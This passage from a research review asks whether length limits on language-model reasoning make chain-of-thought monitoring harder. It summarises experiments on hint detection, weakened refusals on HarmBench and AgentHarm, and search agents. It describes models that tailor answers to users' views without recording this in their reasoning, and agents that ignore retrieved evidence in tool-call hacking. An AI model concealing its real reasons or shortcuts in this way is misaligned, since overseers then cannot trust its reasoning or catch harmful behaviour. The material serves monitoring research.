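OpenAI found that monitoring works better when a model thinks for longer. In its tests, a smaller model set to high reasoning effort could match a larger one set to low effort and be easier to monitor, but it used more compute, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Changing one model's effort setting is an experiment, so it can show that more reasoning helps the monitor. OpenAI also found that models which think longer tend to be more monitorable, but this is a correlation, since those models differ in other ways. Neither finding tests a length penalty, which changes the model itself. However, OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the ways reinforcement learning could harm monitoring.

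OpenAI also tried asking a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had made meaningful use of the hint. This made monitoring more effective, especially when the original reasoning was short. The extra tokens are needed only for answers that someone wants to inspect. These results are preliminary.

A direct experiment suggests the opposite. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics with three limits on response length and measured how well a monitor could detect planted hints.

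| Limit in training | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The model with the tightest limit was the easiest to monitor, although its accuracy was slightly lower. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a longer limit encourages diffuse, repetitive reasoning. The experiment is a causal test, but it used one very small model, and a hard limit is only one form of length pressure. The choice of training problems mattered more, with an average of 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones.

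These results may be compatible with the losses at 512 tokens. A limit of 4,096 tokens still allows a long explanation, so it may mostly remove digressions, as a moderate penalty seemed to do when it raised accuracy in Nohara and colleagues' experiments. A target of a few hundred tokens may also remove the reasons themselves. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested the whole range of lengths on one model.

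Work by Xiong and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a good score on the hint tests always means the answer came from the reasoning shown. They examined attention, a measure of which earlier text a model draws on as it writes, and found that it correlated with scores. Models scored higher when their answers and reasoning attended more to the question, and lower when their answers attended more to the reasoning.

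### Refusals can change too

Shortening a model's reasoning can also change the behavior that a monitor is meant to catch. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models whose reasoning was shortened by various methods with their original versions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, and AgentHarm is a set of harmful tasks that involve several steps and tools.

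| Version | Safe responses on HarmBench | Harmful tasks completed on AgentHarm | Accuracy on questions in 29 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| L1 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% |
| Original, told to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% |

L1 training made the model more accurate and less safe, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have counted it as an improvement. Any training can weaken a model's refusals, so the L1 result may not be due to length. But an instruction to be concise, with no training, also lowered the HarmBench score by almost 6 points, which suggests that brevity has some effect. The effect also varies between models, and L1 lowered the score by only 1.5 points on a weaker 7-billion-parameter model. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether a monitor could have spotted the harmful behavior from the reasoning.

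### Search agents, whose queries stay visible

None of these experiments on length and monitoring trained or tested an agent that chose its own searches. Most of the hint tests used exam questions without tools. In part of the advice test, the model received the user's views as a tool result, but the researchers had written the tool call in advance, and the monitor never saw the result.

When a length penalty shortens the text a search agent writes between searches, monitors can still read its queries and the retrieved pages in the log. In AutoSearch's run about the actor Katie Sagona, for instance, none of the three pages in the log was about her, so a reader could tell that the answer had no support even if the agent had written no reasoning.

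The log is less useful when it contains the evidence but the agent ignored it, as in the tool-call hacking that Ma and colleagues describe, because the queries and pages look the same as those of an agent that used the evidence. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports the same shortcut in agents rewarded only for the final answer.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, designed the advice test and ran it on 15 open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The same information about the user appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. When a model tailored its answer to the user's views, its reasoning recorded that decision less often if the information had come from a tool. The gap appeared in all 15 models and ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

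Gema and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning helped a monitor. Adding the reasoning detectably helped GPT-5.6-Luna only when the information was in the user's message, while it helped the older GPT-4o-mini whether the information was there or in a tool result. A capable monitor may therefore lose little when an agent writes less about its tool results, because that reasoning added little in the first place. However, the study did not shorten any model's reasoning, and its models read one prepared result instead of running a search.

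Nobody seems to have measured how much visible queries and results make up for shorter reasoning. OpenAI found that actions and answers alone are a poor substitute for reasoning, which is a reason to doubt that they make up for much, although the finding averages over many kinds of task. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of long agent tasks with hidden objectives, but even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete its tasks reliably enough for evaluation. A penalty on search calls raises a different problem because it removes queries and pages from the log, which can leave a monitor with only the agent's account of what it remembers.
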